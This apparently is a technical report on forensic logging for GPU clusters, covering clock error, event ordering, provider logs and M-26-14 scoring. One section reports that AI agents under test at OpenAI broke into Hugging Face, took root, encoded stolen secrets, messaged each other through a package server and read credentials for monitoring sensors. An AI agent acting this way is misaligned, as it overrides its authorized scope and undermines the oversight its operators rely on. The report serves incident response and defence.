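| Facebook | Chrony with hardware timestamps | Mostly within 0.1 milliseconds |
| Elbakoury and Sharma | PTP | 50 to 100 nanoseconds (median) |
| Dalal and Li | Firefly | Under 10 nanoseconds between network cards |

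PTP's rare large errors are not much worse than its typical ones. *Nanosecond Precision Time Synchronization for Optical Data Center Networks* (2024) reports a 99.9th-percentile error of 28 nanoseconds for its own method, 3.8 times better than PTP, which implies about 106 nanoseconds for PTP. The error bound a server can guarantee is larger. In a simulation in *SplitSim* (2024), chrony reported a maximum error of 11 microseconds with NTP and 943 nanoseconds with PTP.

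Chrony is accurate enough for most security work. Facebook notes that matching logs between machines often requires millisecond accuracy, and logins, job starts and file opens are usually seconds apart. PTP is worth having for events on the fabric, where a message takes microseconds. When Elbakoury and Sharma sent 100,000 test messages between five machines that used NTP, 45 percent of the timestamp pairs were in the wrong order, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

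A clock that no longer receives corrections is the bigger danger for an investigation. If the time service on a server fails on Friday evening, its clock can be more than four seconds off by Monday morning. Li, Dukkipati and colleagues at Google note that failures can also greatly widen the possible error in precise systems. The team should therefore collect each machine's offset and estimated error once a minute. At 100 bytes a reading, that adds 156 MB a day.

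The clock offset that a time daemon reports can be wrong. In one Facebook example, ntpd reported an offset of 0.185 milliseconds, but laboratory tests showed that its real error could reach 10 milliseconds. Facebook checked its servers against a portable device with an atomic clock and a satellite receiver, and a team can do the same for a few of its machines.

### When two timestamps establish an order

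Timestamps put two events in order only if the events lie further apart than the sum of their clock errors. If event a has time tₐ and a largest plausible error uₐ, and event b has t_b and u_b, then a came first if

t_b − tₐ > uₐ + u_b

If two machines' clocks are each within 0.2 milliseconds of the correct time, their timestamps can show the order of events that are more than 0.4 milliseconds apart. If each clock is off by up to 10 milliseconds, the events must be more than 20 milliseconds apart. If one of the clocks has gone a day without correction, they must be more than 1.7 seconds apart.

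Elbakoury and Sharma show how plausible timestamps can mislead. Machine A sends a message at 1,000 microseconds, and it reaches machine B 50 microseconds later. B's clock is 250 microseconds slow, so B records the arrival at 800, and the message appears to arrive before it was sent. They assume an NTP error of about 500 microseconds per machine, so two timestamps must differ by more than 1,000 microseconds to establish their order, and these differ by only 200. With their PTP-based system, the error is at most 0.22 microseconds per machine, so the true gap of 50 microseconds is more than enough to establish the order.

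The 500 microseconds in that example is a standard deviation, so about a third of the errors are larger than that if they follow a normal distribution. An investigator should use a limit that the error rarely exceeds, such as three standard deviations (1,500 microseconds).

Ordinary timestamps don't include a limit on clock error. NVIDIA notes that some synchronization methods require every node to know its clock's uncertainty as well as the time, and Elbakoury and Sharma's system attaches an uncertainty to every record. Most of the logs covered in this report have no field for uncertainty, so the analyst has to look it up in the collected clock readings.

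### Ordering events by cause

Some orders need no clock. A user submits a job before it starts, and a program opens a file before it reads it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport formalized this idea as the relation "happened before", which has three rules:

1. If one process does a and later does b, then a happened before b.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

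Two events that these rules don't connect are called concurrent, and only clocks can put them in order.

In the example case, the sbatch command on login02 sends a request to the Slurm controller, which sends the job to node0713. There the batch script starts Python, which sends requests to the Lustre metadata server to open the weight files. By the third rule, the command on login02 happened before Python opened the first weight file, even if every clock was wrong.

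To use this chain, the analyst needs identifiers that link the records. The job ID 4182907 appears in Slurm's accounting, the process events and the Lustre changelog. The link between the SSH login and the job submission is weaker because it relies on the user name, machine and time. The Linux audit system and the Lustre changelog also number their entries, so the analyst can recover the order within each log even if the clock jumps.

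Knowing which event must have come first can also limit a clock error that nobody measured. The controller recorded the job's start at 02:08:40, and node0713 recorded the start of Python at 02:08:41.2. Python can't have started before the job, so the node's clock was at most 1.2 seconds ahead of the controller's. At the end, the node's Slurm log recorded the script finishing at 02:44:02.6, and the controller, which is notified afterwards, recorded it at 02:44:03. The controller logs whole seconds, so its entry could be from any time up to 02:44:04, and the node's clock was at most 1.4 seconds behind.

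### Clock faults that MUNGE exposes

MUNGE, Slurm's usual authentication service, records the creation time in each credential and encrypts it with a key that all the machines share. The receiving machine decrypts the credential and compares the time with its own clock. By default, it rejects a credential more than five minutes old as "expired" and one dated more than five minutes in the future as "rewound".

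A node whose clock is ten minutes off therefore can't work with the controller, and Slurm soon marks it as down. Either error message should trigger an alert that includes the word "clock", because administrators may otherwise look for a network fault.

MUNGE catches sudden clock errors, such as a wrong date after a technician replaces a server's main board. It won't catch ordinary drift, since a clock that loses 1.7 seconds a day takes almost six months to fall five minutes behind. If the controller and a node were exchanging credentials normally on the night of a past incident, their clocks were probably within about five minutes of each other.

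### Other ways timestamps mislead

Even a machine with a perfect clock can write a misleading timestamp, most often because of time zones. The researcher's laptop has its screen locked from 23:10 on Monday to 08:35 on Tuesday, which covers the SSH login at 01:52. The two records can be compared directly because the example company keeps both in UTC. If the laptop had recorded Californian time, the screen would have locked at 06:10 UTC on Tuesday, and someone could have been typing on it at 01:52. The collector should convert every time to UTC and keep the original text beside it. The US government's logging memorandum M-26-14, which a later section covers, has its own rule for timestamps.

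Many log stores sort records by arrival time by default. In the example, the alert on outgoing traffic arrives at 02:14:20, but the process event that shows the transfer program may not become searchable until 02:17:30. Sorting by arrival would then put the traffic before the program that caused it. The store should keep both the event time and the arrival time. An event can't happen after its record arrives, so an event time later than the arrival time means the source's clock is ahead of the store's.

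Buffering causes a similar problem. If a node loses its network connection for three hours, the records it buffered arrive in one burst when it reconnects. They keep their event times if the node timestamped them, but some programs leave that to the log server, which stamps the whole burst with its arrival time.

A counter reading covers an interval, so stamping it with only the end time makes the bytes appear to have moved later than they did. The timeline should store both the start and end of each interval.

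Clocks also change suddenly, for example when an administrator sets one by hand. This audit rule records such changes on 64-bit systems:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S clock_settime,settimeofday -k time-change
```

Time services usually adjust the clock through a different system call, and including it in the rule would flood the log. The services' own logs record large jumps. Facebook found that ntpd's clock was off by 10 milliseconds after every restart and recovered slowly, so the minutes after a restart need a wider limit.

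Operators occasionally add a leap second to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. Facebook "smears" it over about 18 hours by running its clocks at a slightly different speed. During those hours, its clocks can differ by up to a second from those of a company that adds the second all at once. Meta (2025) considers new leap seconds a risk to data centers and considers smearing outdated.

### The example case as one timeline

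The table combines six sources. The servers' clocks were within a millisecond of the reference time, but the router on the external line was 2.4 seconds slow. The team measured the router's offset only at 08:30 the next morning, more than six hours after the transfer began. The offset could have drifted by almost half a second in either direction in that time, so the router's times have a margin of error of 0.5 seconds either way. Slurm and the SSH log record times in whole seconds, so the time of each entry is known only to within one second.

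| Source | Event | Recorded | Clock error | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH log on login02 | res117 logs in | 01:52:06 | Under 1 ms | 01:52:06.0 to 07.0 |
| Slurm accounting | Job submission | 02:08:12 | Under 1 ms | 02:08:12.0 to 13.0 |
| Slurm accounting | Job start | 02:08:40 | Under 1 ms | 02:08:40.0 to 41.0 |
| Process events on node0713 | Python starts | 02:08:41.2 | Under 1 ms | 02:08:41.2 |
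| Lustre changelog | First weight file opens | 02:09:05.1 | Under 1 ms | 02:09:05.1 |
| Storage servers' byte totals | Job finishes reading 2 TB | 02:13:00 | Under 1 ms | 02:12:00 to 02:13:00 |
| Process events on node0713 | Transfer program starts | 02:12:30.4 | Under 1 ms | 02:12:30.4 |
| Flow records on the external line | First packet leaves | 02:12:28.6 | 2.4 s slow | 02:12:30.5 to 31.5 |
| Lustre changelog | Last weight file closes | 02:12:52.3 | Under 1 ms | 02:12:52.3 |
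| Flow records on the external line | Last packet leaves | 02:43:55.2 | 2.4 s slow | 02:43:57.1 to 58.1 |
| Slurm accounting | Job end | 02:44:03 | Under 1 ms | 02:44:03.0 to 04.0 |

In the uncorrected timestamps, the first outgoing packet appears 1.8 seconds before the program that sent it started. An impossible order like this is a good reason to check the clocks, and here the correction fixes it.

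With the earliest and latest possible times in a table, a query can list the pairs of events whose order the timestamps leave open:

```sql
SELECT a.event, b.event
FROM timeline a
JOIN timeline b ON a.id < b.id
WHERE a.earliest <= b.latest
  AND b.earliest <= a.latest;
```

It returns three pairs of events, and each includes the moment the job finished reading. The order of one pair is certain, because the job must have finished reading the last file before closing it. For the other two, it remains unclear whether the job had finished reading when the transfer program started and when the first packet left. The storage servers had delivered 1.7 TB by 02:12:00. At the same average speed, the remaining 300 GB would have taken until about 02:12:31, within a second of the transfer's start.

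Not knowing the order makes little practical difference, because the external line could have carried at most about 27 GB by the time the last file closed. Nearly all of the 2 TB was therefore on node0713 at that moment, in memory or on its SSD, so the team should preserve the node's disk before another job overwrites it.

### Reconstructing the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators built a timeline of the agents' thousands of actions from records split between two companies.

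According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts real signals from daily noise in the company's security telemetry helped to raise the alarm. The correlation of several signals pointed to the compromise. The alarm came late, however. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes the company's later report, which says that several security layers produced signals during the attack but nobody raised the alerts' severity as they should have. About two thirds of the recovered actions fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

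The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to the company's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), most of the evidence was in the agents' own logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion, and matched them with its own records from the data-processing nodes, API and affected pod.

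Few victims get an intruder's logs, so a security team can't count on having them. The logs also need checking, because the intruder controls their contents. Hugging Face's own records provided that check only for actions that reached its systems.

Reading the clusters by hand at one minute each would take about 105 hours. Hugging Face instead had language-model agents read the log, rebuild the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

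Decoding was also essential. According to noze, a plain text search found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs because the agents had encoded much of their data.

Hugging Face doesn't give an error rate for the models' reading. A team can estimate one by having a person check a random sample of actions. By the same 3/n rule as for classifiers, finding no mistakes in 300 sampled actions would put the error rate below about 1 percent.

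The two companies' timelines differ in places. noze dates the first command with root rights on the outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. A clock would take decades to drift by hours, so it is more likely that the companies worked from different records and that OpenAI listed the earliest time it could confirm. A joint timeline should therefore name the record behind each entry.

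### The alerts that came earlier

OpenAI had received several signals about its agents before Hugging Face was breached. The signals centered on an internal software package server, which the agents had also begun using to leave each other messages.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Among the signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, according to Axios |
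| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port scan in the research network | Responders traced it to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that someone had gained administrator rights, took the server offline and revoked credentials |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related API calls | Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37 |

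Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew attention to the first two. The response on 5 July was substantial, but it dealt with the server and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the message exchange and its significance weren't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response at that time, although the responders on 27 June had already described the message exchange.

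OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Each alert seemed innocent on its own because a security evaluation is supposed to produce attacks. But a port scan and an administrator-level compromise involving the same server within nine days are harder to dismiss when seen together. A SIEM can connect them by showing each new alert alongside every alert from the past 30 days that involves the same server, account or workload.

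Shared identifiers also showed that the two companies were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI reported Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that appeared in both investigations.

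OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is about a known incident, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

A new deadline may help more. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert from this monitoring to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 19 July came from a different tool, so the rule might not have covered it. But a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

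## Getting logs from the provider of a rented cluster

The example company owns its cluster, so its security team can turn on any of the records described so far. Many companies rent their GPUs instead, and the provider then owns the switches, storage servers and management controllers. These devices produce the records that survive when an intruder gains root on a node, and the customer can read them only if the provider delivers them.

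### Who holds which log

Providers rent out GPUs in three main forms. A virtual machine runs under a hypervisor, the provider's software that divides a physical server and isolates its users from one another. A bare-metal server runs the customer's operating system directly on the hardware. In a managed service, the provider also runs Slurm or Kubernetes, on either virtual machines or bare-metal servers.

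| Log | Virtual machines | Bare-metal servers | Managed Slurm or Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and processes on a node | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it can install its own collector |
| Scheduler or Kubernetes API server | Customer | Customer | Provider, which may pass it on |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None exists | Provider, if the nodes are virtual |
| Management controller | Provider | Usually the provider | Provider |
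| Fabric manager, storage servers, provider staff, building entry | Provider | Provider | Provider |

There are exceptions. A customer that installs its own parallel file system on rented nodes, for example, also keeps that system's logs.

If the example company rented virtual machines and ran Slurm on them itself, it would still have the SSH login, Slurm's accounting, the process events and the GPU readings. It would lose the Lustre changelog, the storage servers' byte totals, the switch counters and the controllers' power readings. The team can replace some of this by applying the kernel audit rule for cached copies to the mounted weights folder, and by keeping flow records on a gateway server that carries all outbound traffic.

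### What five providers deliver

The US National Security Agency's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024) warns that cloud providers may leave critical logs off by default and advises customers to consider logging when choosing a provider. The table compares three general-purpose clouds with CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialize in GPUs.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | CoreWeave | Nebius |
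|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API audit log | On | On for changes | On for changes | Customer can forward it | On |
| Kubernetes audit log | Off by default | On for changes, off for most reads | Off by default | In a dashboard, and customer can forward it | Off by default, changes only |
| GPU and fabric metrics | GPU use on HyperPod, after setup | GPU and network metrics | InfiniBand counters, read on the node | Dashboards, forwarding through support staff | GPU and InfiniBand, from an agent on each node |
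| Object-storage reads | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default | Setting on each bucket | Off by default, in preview |
| Staff access | Support's API calls, in CloudTrail | Access Transparency | Customer Lockbox | Support Access Management | Ask the provider |
| Delay | About 5 minutes for CloudTrail | "Near real-time" | Several minutes | No figure, 24 hours for staff commands | No service level |
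| Retention | 90 days for API changes, customer sets the rest | 400 days for changes, 30 days by default for the rest | 90 days for the API log, customer sets the rest | No commitment, 12 months for staff commands | 14 days for Kubernetes logs and metrics |
| Price | $0.10 per 100,000 object reads logged | $0.50 per GiB after 50 free GiB a month | API log free, the rest by volume | Ask the provider | Free during the preview |

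HyperPod, AWS's managed service for training clusters, exports Slurm and node metrics only after the customer sets up a monitoring stack. On Azure, a customer can read 22 hardware counters per InfiniBand port on its own nodes, according to jingchaozhang's *Monitoring IB Counters with Prometheus and Grafana*. These counters show retransmissions and connection failures. The Azure counters are read on the node and the Nebius agent runs there, so neither can replace the switch's own count.

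Nebius' *Logs in Managed Service for Kubernetes®* describes the audit log as a record of operations that modify a cluster. Listing every secret in a namespace doesn't modify the cluster, so the log may not record it. A customer should run the dummy-secret test described earlier before relying on the log. The nodes' system logs are off by default. Turning them on for an existing node group recreates every node in it, so customers should do this before training starts.

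**Object reads.** To see who read the weights on Nebius, a customer has to set the bucket to log all actions, because another setting logs only changes. Nebius' *Quotas in Audit Logs* lists a default limit of 1,000 object events per second per region, and Nebius drops events above that limit.

The example job would exceed that limit. Reading 2 TB in 80 seconds in 8 MiB parts takes about 3,000 requests a second, so Nebius would drop two thirds of the events. The remaining records would cover about 0.67 TB, or 34 percent of the model, which is too little to trigger the whole-model test. Either a higher quota or 64 MiB parts, which cut the rate to about 370 requests a second, would fix this. Nebius also graphs the dropped events, and any number above zero should raise an alert.

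**Retention.** The Kubernetes records of a job that ran on 15 September are gone after 14 days, which is far too soon for a case like Ding's. Nebius also has a separate audit service, whose records can be exported to a storage bucket. Each export runs once and covers a fixed period, so the customer needs to schedule a daily export.

CoreWeave's forwarding service, Telemetry Relay, sends audit logs to an HTTPS address or an S3 bucket as they arise. CoreWeave's support staff handle platform logs and metrics case by case. The company does not commit to keeping Kubernetes audit logs for later requests, so a customer who sets up forwarding after an incident may find that the earlier logs are gone.

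On Google Cloud, longer retention is cheap. The example cluster's 14 GB a day of logs and audit records would cost about $170 a month to store at list price. Keeping two years of them would add about $90 a month, at $0.01 per GiB a month for logs older than 30 days.

### The 2023 theft of US government email

Price can keep customers from getting logs that exist. In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading mailboxes at more than 20 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in, so the victims had no failed logins or stolen passwords to notice.

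The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert on unusual MailItemsAccessed log entries, which record when a program opens messages in a mailbox. Its staff reported the problem to Microsoft. At the time, Microsoft sold these logs only with a premium license, so a customer on the standard license could have had the same emails stolen with no record of it.

In July 2023 Microsoft announced that standard customers would get this and other log types at no extra charge, and that it would keep their audit logs for 180 days instead of 90. US federal agencies got the wider access in February 2024.

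CISA used the case to argue, in an article that NSA cites, that vendors should provide important logs for free. The case is a reason for anyone renting a cluster to check before signing which license includes records of reads, since usually only records of changes are free.

### Records of the provider's own staff

The provider's engineers are administrators whom the customer doesn't employ, so the question of who acted as administrator has to cover them too.

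Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs record what Google's staff do with a customer's content, while its ordinary audit logs record what the customer's own people do (*Overview of Access Transparency*). An Access Transparency entry gives the resource, the action, the time and the reason, such as a support case number. It also gives the employee's job category, employer and country, but no name. If an AI support agent did the work, the job title is "Support Agent" and the country fields contain only question marks.

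Some entries are easy to misread. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, the label DATA_READ means a Google employee had permission to read customer data, not necessarily that they read any.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists what produces no entry at all:

- access that the law forbids Google to disclose
- access by Google staff to whom the customer has granted permission itself
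- work that doesn't target the customer's data, such as a query for the average record size across many customers
- the names of projects, buckets, virtual machines and clusters
- Google's standard automated systems, which run code that several people have reviewed

The second gap is the easiest to close, because Google's ordinary audit logs, if the customer has enabled them, cover those employees. The fourth gap is a reason not to name a bucket after an unreleased model. Google Cloud lists no limitations for its virtual machines, Kubernetes service, object storage or managed Lustre, but access to data in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform isn't always logged.

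With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a customer receives a request when an engineer needs its data to solve a problem, and has four days to approve or reject the request before it expires. Microsoft lists the creation, approval, denial and expiry of requests as the logged operations. These entries show that an engineer had permission to access the data, but not what the engineer did afterwards.

Lockbox sends no request in emergencies, which include major outages and security investigations, or for legal demands. It also sends none when an engineer accidentally sees customer data, for example in a packet capture on a network device. The independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) still considers Lockbox useful for sensitive data and notes that most key Azure services support it.

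CoreWeave introduced its version, Support Access Management, in March 2026. Customers have to ask for it. Once it is on, a CoreWeave employee's request for access expires if it goes unanswered for two hours, and approved access ends after eight hours. The customer can have the requests and approvals forwarded automatically. CoreWeave provides the commands an employee ran only on request, within 24 hours, and keeps them for 12 months. If the approval system is down, CoreWeave asks for approval by Slack or email, so the customer should save those messages with the logs.

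On physical servers, CoreWeave's engineers typically log in as a user called "acc" with sudo rights. The customer can record that account's commands as they happen in its own process events.

Crusoe, another GPU cloud, leaves support access off until the customer enables it. A status command then shows each active request with the engineer's ID, the reason and the expiry time. The example request in Crusoe's *Support Access* lasts 28 hours. The command lists only active requests, so the team should save its output regularly. Turning access off doesn't end existing sessions, because Kubernetes can't revoke a certificate. To end them, the customer also has to remove the support roles from the cluster.

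Customers can also hold the encryption keys outside the provider's systems. The provider must then request a key to decrypt stored weights, and the customer can log those requests. Google can attach a reason to each one. The log does not cover access to weights that a running job has already decrypted into memory.

### Contract terms to ask for

Documentation can change without the customer's agreement. CoreWeave's *Use Telemetry Relay to forward logs and metrics* advertised "guaranteed delivery" in March 2026, and by July the wording was "reliable delivery". Nebius (2025) reserves the right to change log retention periods from time to time. Its audit service has no service level either. A customer that depends on a log should therefore have it written into the contract, with these terms:

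1. The contract names each log type and its default setting. The list should include management-controller logins on the customer's nodes, changes to its fabric partitions, and file opens and bytes read on its storage.
2. The provider keeps logins and staff access for two years, or forwards them so that the customer can. It stops deleting related logs as soon as the customer reports an incident.
3. Audit logs arrive within five minutes. After an incident, the other logs arrive within four hours, and someone at the provider can cut off a node's outside connection at any time of night. In the example case, the team had about 25 minutes to do that.
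4. The provider names its clock source and the largest error it allows, uses UTC, and marks whether a timestamp is the time of the event or of its arrival.
5. The customer receives notice before staff access, or within a day after an emergency. The notice gives a stable ID for the employee, the reason, the machine, the start and end times, and the commands.
6. The provider reports dropped records and gives notice before it changes a log's content or retention.

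US federal agencies also have to consider how memorandum M-26-14 applies to third parties, which the next section covers.

A customer's bargaining power depends on how much it rents. At the earlier assumption of $2 per GPU-hour, a customer renting 8,192 GPUs pays about $144 million a year and can negotiate terms that a customer renting eight can't.

### Why providers refuse, and what they may offer instead

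A provider's strongest reason to refuse to share logs is the privacy of its other customers. A shared storage server's log contains their file names and addresses, and a fabric manager's log covers every port on the network. The provider can filter the log down to the customer's own nodes, ports and buckets. Where filtering is too hard, dedicated hardware removes the problem. CoreWeave, for instance, offers single-tenant storage clusters.

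Providers also want to protect their own systems. A complete fabric or hypervisor log shows the network layout and software versions, which would help an intruder who had taken over one customer's account. Instead of sharing these logs, the provider can answer narrow questions during an incident, such as whether anyone logged in to node0713's management controller between 01:52 and 02:44. The customer then has to trust the answer, unless the contract lets an independent investigator read the original log.

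Provider staff have a claim to privacy, and attackers could use their names for phishing. Logging a stable ID instead of a name is a reasonable compromise, because the customer can still see when the same engineer returns. Google also replaces the country with a continent for employees in countries with small populations, presumably because the country and job together could identify the person.

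Requiring a customer's approval before access can delay urgent repairs. A provider can't wait for approval while a storage system is losing data, which is why there are emergency exceptions. CoreWeave doesn't count the time it spends waiting for approval as downtime, so the customer bears the consequences of a slow answer. It recommends having approvers in several time zones.

When a provider won't share certain logs in any form, the usual substitute is a third-party audit report. The most common is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Microsoft cites SOC 2 audits as validation of its controls on staff access to customer data. The customer should check that the report's scope includes the GPU clusters and their management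 network.

Auditors often test a sample. If one of 1,000 staff sessions lacked approval, an auditor who checks 25 of them has a 2.5 percent chance of finding it. A customer can instead ask the provider to compare every session with its approval, as in the query for administrator sessions, and have the auditor confirm that the comparison was complete.

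## Checking the logging against written requirements and by test

Several governments and standards bodies have specified what organizations should log. The most detailed of these rules binds only US civilian agencies, but any cluster operator can use its scoring scheme. A team can score well and still fail to notice a theft in progress, so it also needs to run tests.

### Who has to follow M-26-14

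The US rule is *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14), a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 22 May 2026. Civilian agencies must follow it for every information system that they run or that a third party runs for them. It exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

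A private laboratory that trains its own model has no duty under M-26-14. If a civilian agency hires a company to run a training cluster, the agency must meet the requirements for that cluster and needs the company's logs to do so, which is a reason for the contract to require them. After a known or suspected break-in, agencies must also give logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

M-26-14 rescinded OMB's 2021 memorandum, *M-21-31*, under which an agency earned the rating "Basic" only if all its components met the requirements. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that August's deadline for level 3, one of the higher ratings. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information. OMB now concedes that keeping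 vast amounts of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

### The eleven activities

M-26-14 lists eleven activities that an agency's logs must support, rather than log types. The table matches these activities with the example cluster's records and alerts.

| Activity | Main record | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Determine the identity behind an operation | Slurm accounting, login logs | Access without an approved request |
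| 2. Determine network addresses, ports and session details | Flow records on the external line | 100 GB sent outside in a day |
| 3. Identify data that someone accessed, changed or destroyed | Lustre changelog | A job reads a whole model |
| 4. Identify changes of privilege | sudo log, group changes | None |
| 5. Identify added, removed or changed equipment | Fabric manager's events, inventory | Unknown device on the fabric |
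| 6. Monitor what security tools report | Fabric manager's alarms | The same alarms, forwarded |
| 7. Look for known indicators of compromise | Flow records, process events | None |
| 8. Look for anomalous activity | Slurm accounting | Unusual size and hour together |
| 9. Determine how much data an incident affected, and what kind | Files opened and bytes read per job | 30-day outgoing total per account |
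| 10. Determine how an attacker got in and moved around | VPN, SSH and process records | Management login that bypasses the gateway |
| 11. Raise automated alerts for all of these | SIEM | Incomplete |

An indicator of compromise is a trace known from earlier attacks, such as a network address or a file's hash. The team can look for these traces by matching published lists of indicators against its flow records and process events. It can also set an alert for any change to a group or permission that has no change ticket.

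All retained logs must also stay searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year after their creation. OMB defines searchable logs as ones analysts can use at once, and retrievable logs as ones that need a preparatory step, such as moving them out of an archive.

The second rule requires logs to carry a "consistently accurate timestamp" from clocks synchronized to a traceable time source by NTP or an equivalent method. OMB gives no maximum error and no time zone. The router in the example case, whose clock is 2.4 seconds slow, would probably fail, but an agency has to set its own limit to know for certain. Limits of 10 milliseconds for servers and one second for network devices would be easy to meet and enough for most investigations.

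### CISA's architecture and the deadlines

M-26-14 left the details to CISA, which published its Logging Reference Architecture on 20 August 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, notes that CISA also encourages critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments to measure themselves against it. The publication date started four deadlines:

| Step | Days allowed | Date |
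|---|---|---|
| Submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA | 90 | 18 November 2026 |
| Reach Level 1 in every element | 120 | 18 December 2026 |
| Reach Level 2 | 180 | 16 February 2027 |
| Reach Level 3 | 320 | 6 July 2027 |

CISA must review the architecture at least once a year. After each update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 to reach Level 2 and 120 to reach Level 3.

According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a connected log source can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. It also advises agencies against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in the SIEM. Output from AI tools that analyze logs counts as derived data, so analysts should be able to trace it back to the original records. This includes language-model summaries like those Hugging Face used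 to reconstruct what happened in its July intrusion.

Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, adds that CISA wants agencies to log the prompts, outputs, decisions and actions of their own AI systems. Barmettler's employer sells M-26-14 readiness assessments, so an agency should check such points in CISA's document before paying for anything.

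### Scoring the example cluster

OMB scores each information system on five elements. Level 0 means that the system misses Level 1.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: share of assets listed | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
| Coverage: share of assets with the required logs searchable and retrievable | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
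| Alerts: share of the minimum requirements | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95%, tuned with methods such as machine learning |
| Retention | 6 months retrievable | 12 months retrievable | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| Log management | Stored | Encrypted at rest | Encrypted at rest and in transit, regularly hashed | Encrypted, access only when needed, permissions reviewed, two approvals to retire logs |

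A system's overall level is the level of its lowest element. Suppose the example cluster belonged to a civilian agency that kept 90 days of logs in the SIEM and six months in object storage, and encrypted and hashed everything.

| Element | State of the example cluster | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | All 1,084 servers, updated daily | 4 |
| Coverage | Required logs from all servers except about five that have failed | 4 |
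| Alerts | Eight of the first ten activities, with regular tuning | 3 |
| Retention | 90 days searchable, six months retrievable | 1 |
| Log management | Encrypted and hashed | 3 |

The cluster is at Level 1 because of retention alone. Keeping the archive for a full year would raise both the retention rating and the cluster's overall rating to Level 3. That would take another 82 TB of object storage, which costs about $23,000 a year at the price assumed earlier.

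Meeting Level 3 of the maturity model still isn't full compliance, because Level 3 requires three months of searchable logs, while the minimum baseline, in a different appendix of the same memorandum, requires six. Barmettler advises agencies to design for the baseline, which seems the safer reading because OMB calls it a minimum. Microsoft charges extra for SIEM logs older than 90 days, and at 60 GB a day, three more searchable months come to about 5.5 TB.

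The coverage score depends heavily on the agency's own plan. If the plan requires logs from the compute nodes, but the cluster collects them only from the 60 control, login and storage servers, coverage is 60 out of 1,084, or 5.5 percent. That is Level 0, which lowers the whole system to Level 0. If the plan requires every node's full system logs, a cluster that keeps most of them only in object storage also fails, because they aren't searchable there. A plan that specifies login messages, fault codes and process starts avoids both problems without much loss of evidence.

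The percentages also give every machine equal weight. A cluster that logs all 1,024 compute nodes and none of the other 60 servers covers 94.5 percent of its assets, which is Level 3. Yet it would have no record of the login to login02, the job's accounting entry or the opening of the weight files. An operator who uses this scheme should add a rule requiring full coverage of those 60 servers.

A private company can reasonably delete session recordings after 30 days, but doing so would put the agency's retention at Level 0 if the plan lists them among the required logs. A year of recordings takes only about 105 GB, so the agency can store them. Protecting a year of administrators' keystrokes is harder.

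### What NIST's overlay adds

M-26-14 covers all kinds of information systems. NIST's overlay supplements NIST's general catalog of security controls with advice for HPC systems. Guo and colleagues released the final edition on 4 May 2026. Like the draft, it adds advice to 60 controls, and six of those in the draft concern logging. The table gives the draft's advice, so a site preparing for an audit should take the exact wording from the final edition.

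| Control | Subject | Advice for HPC systems | Check on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
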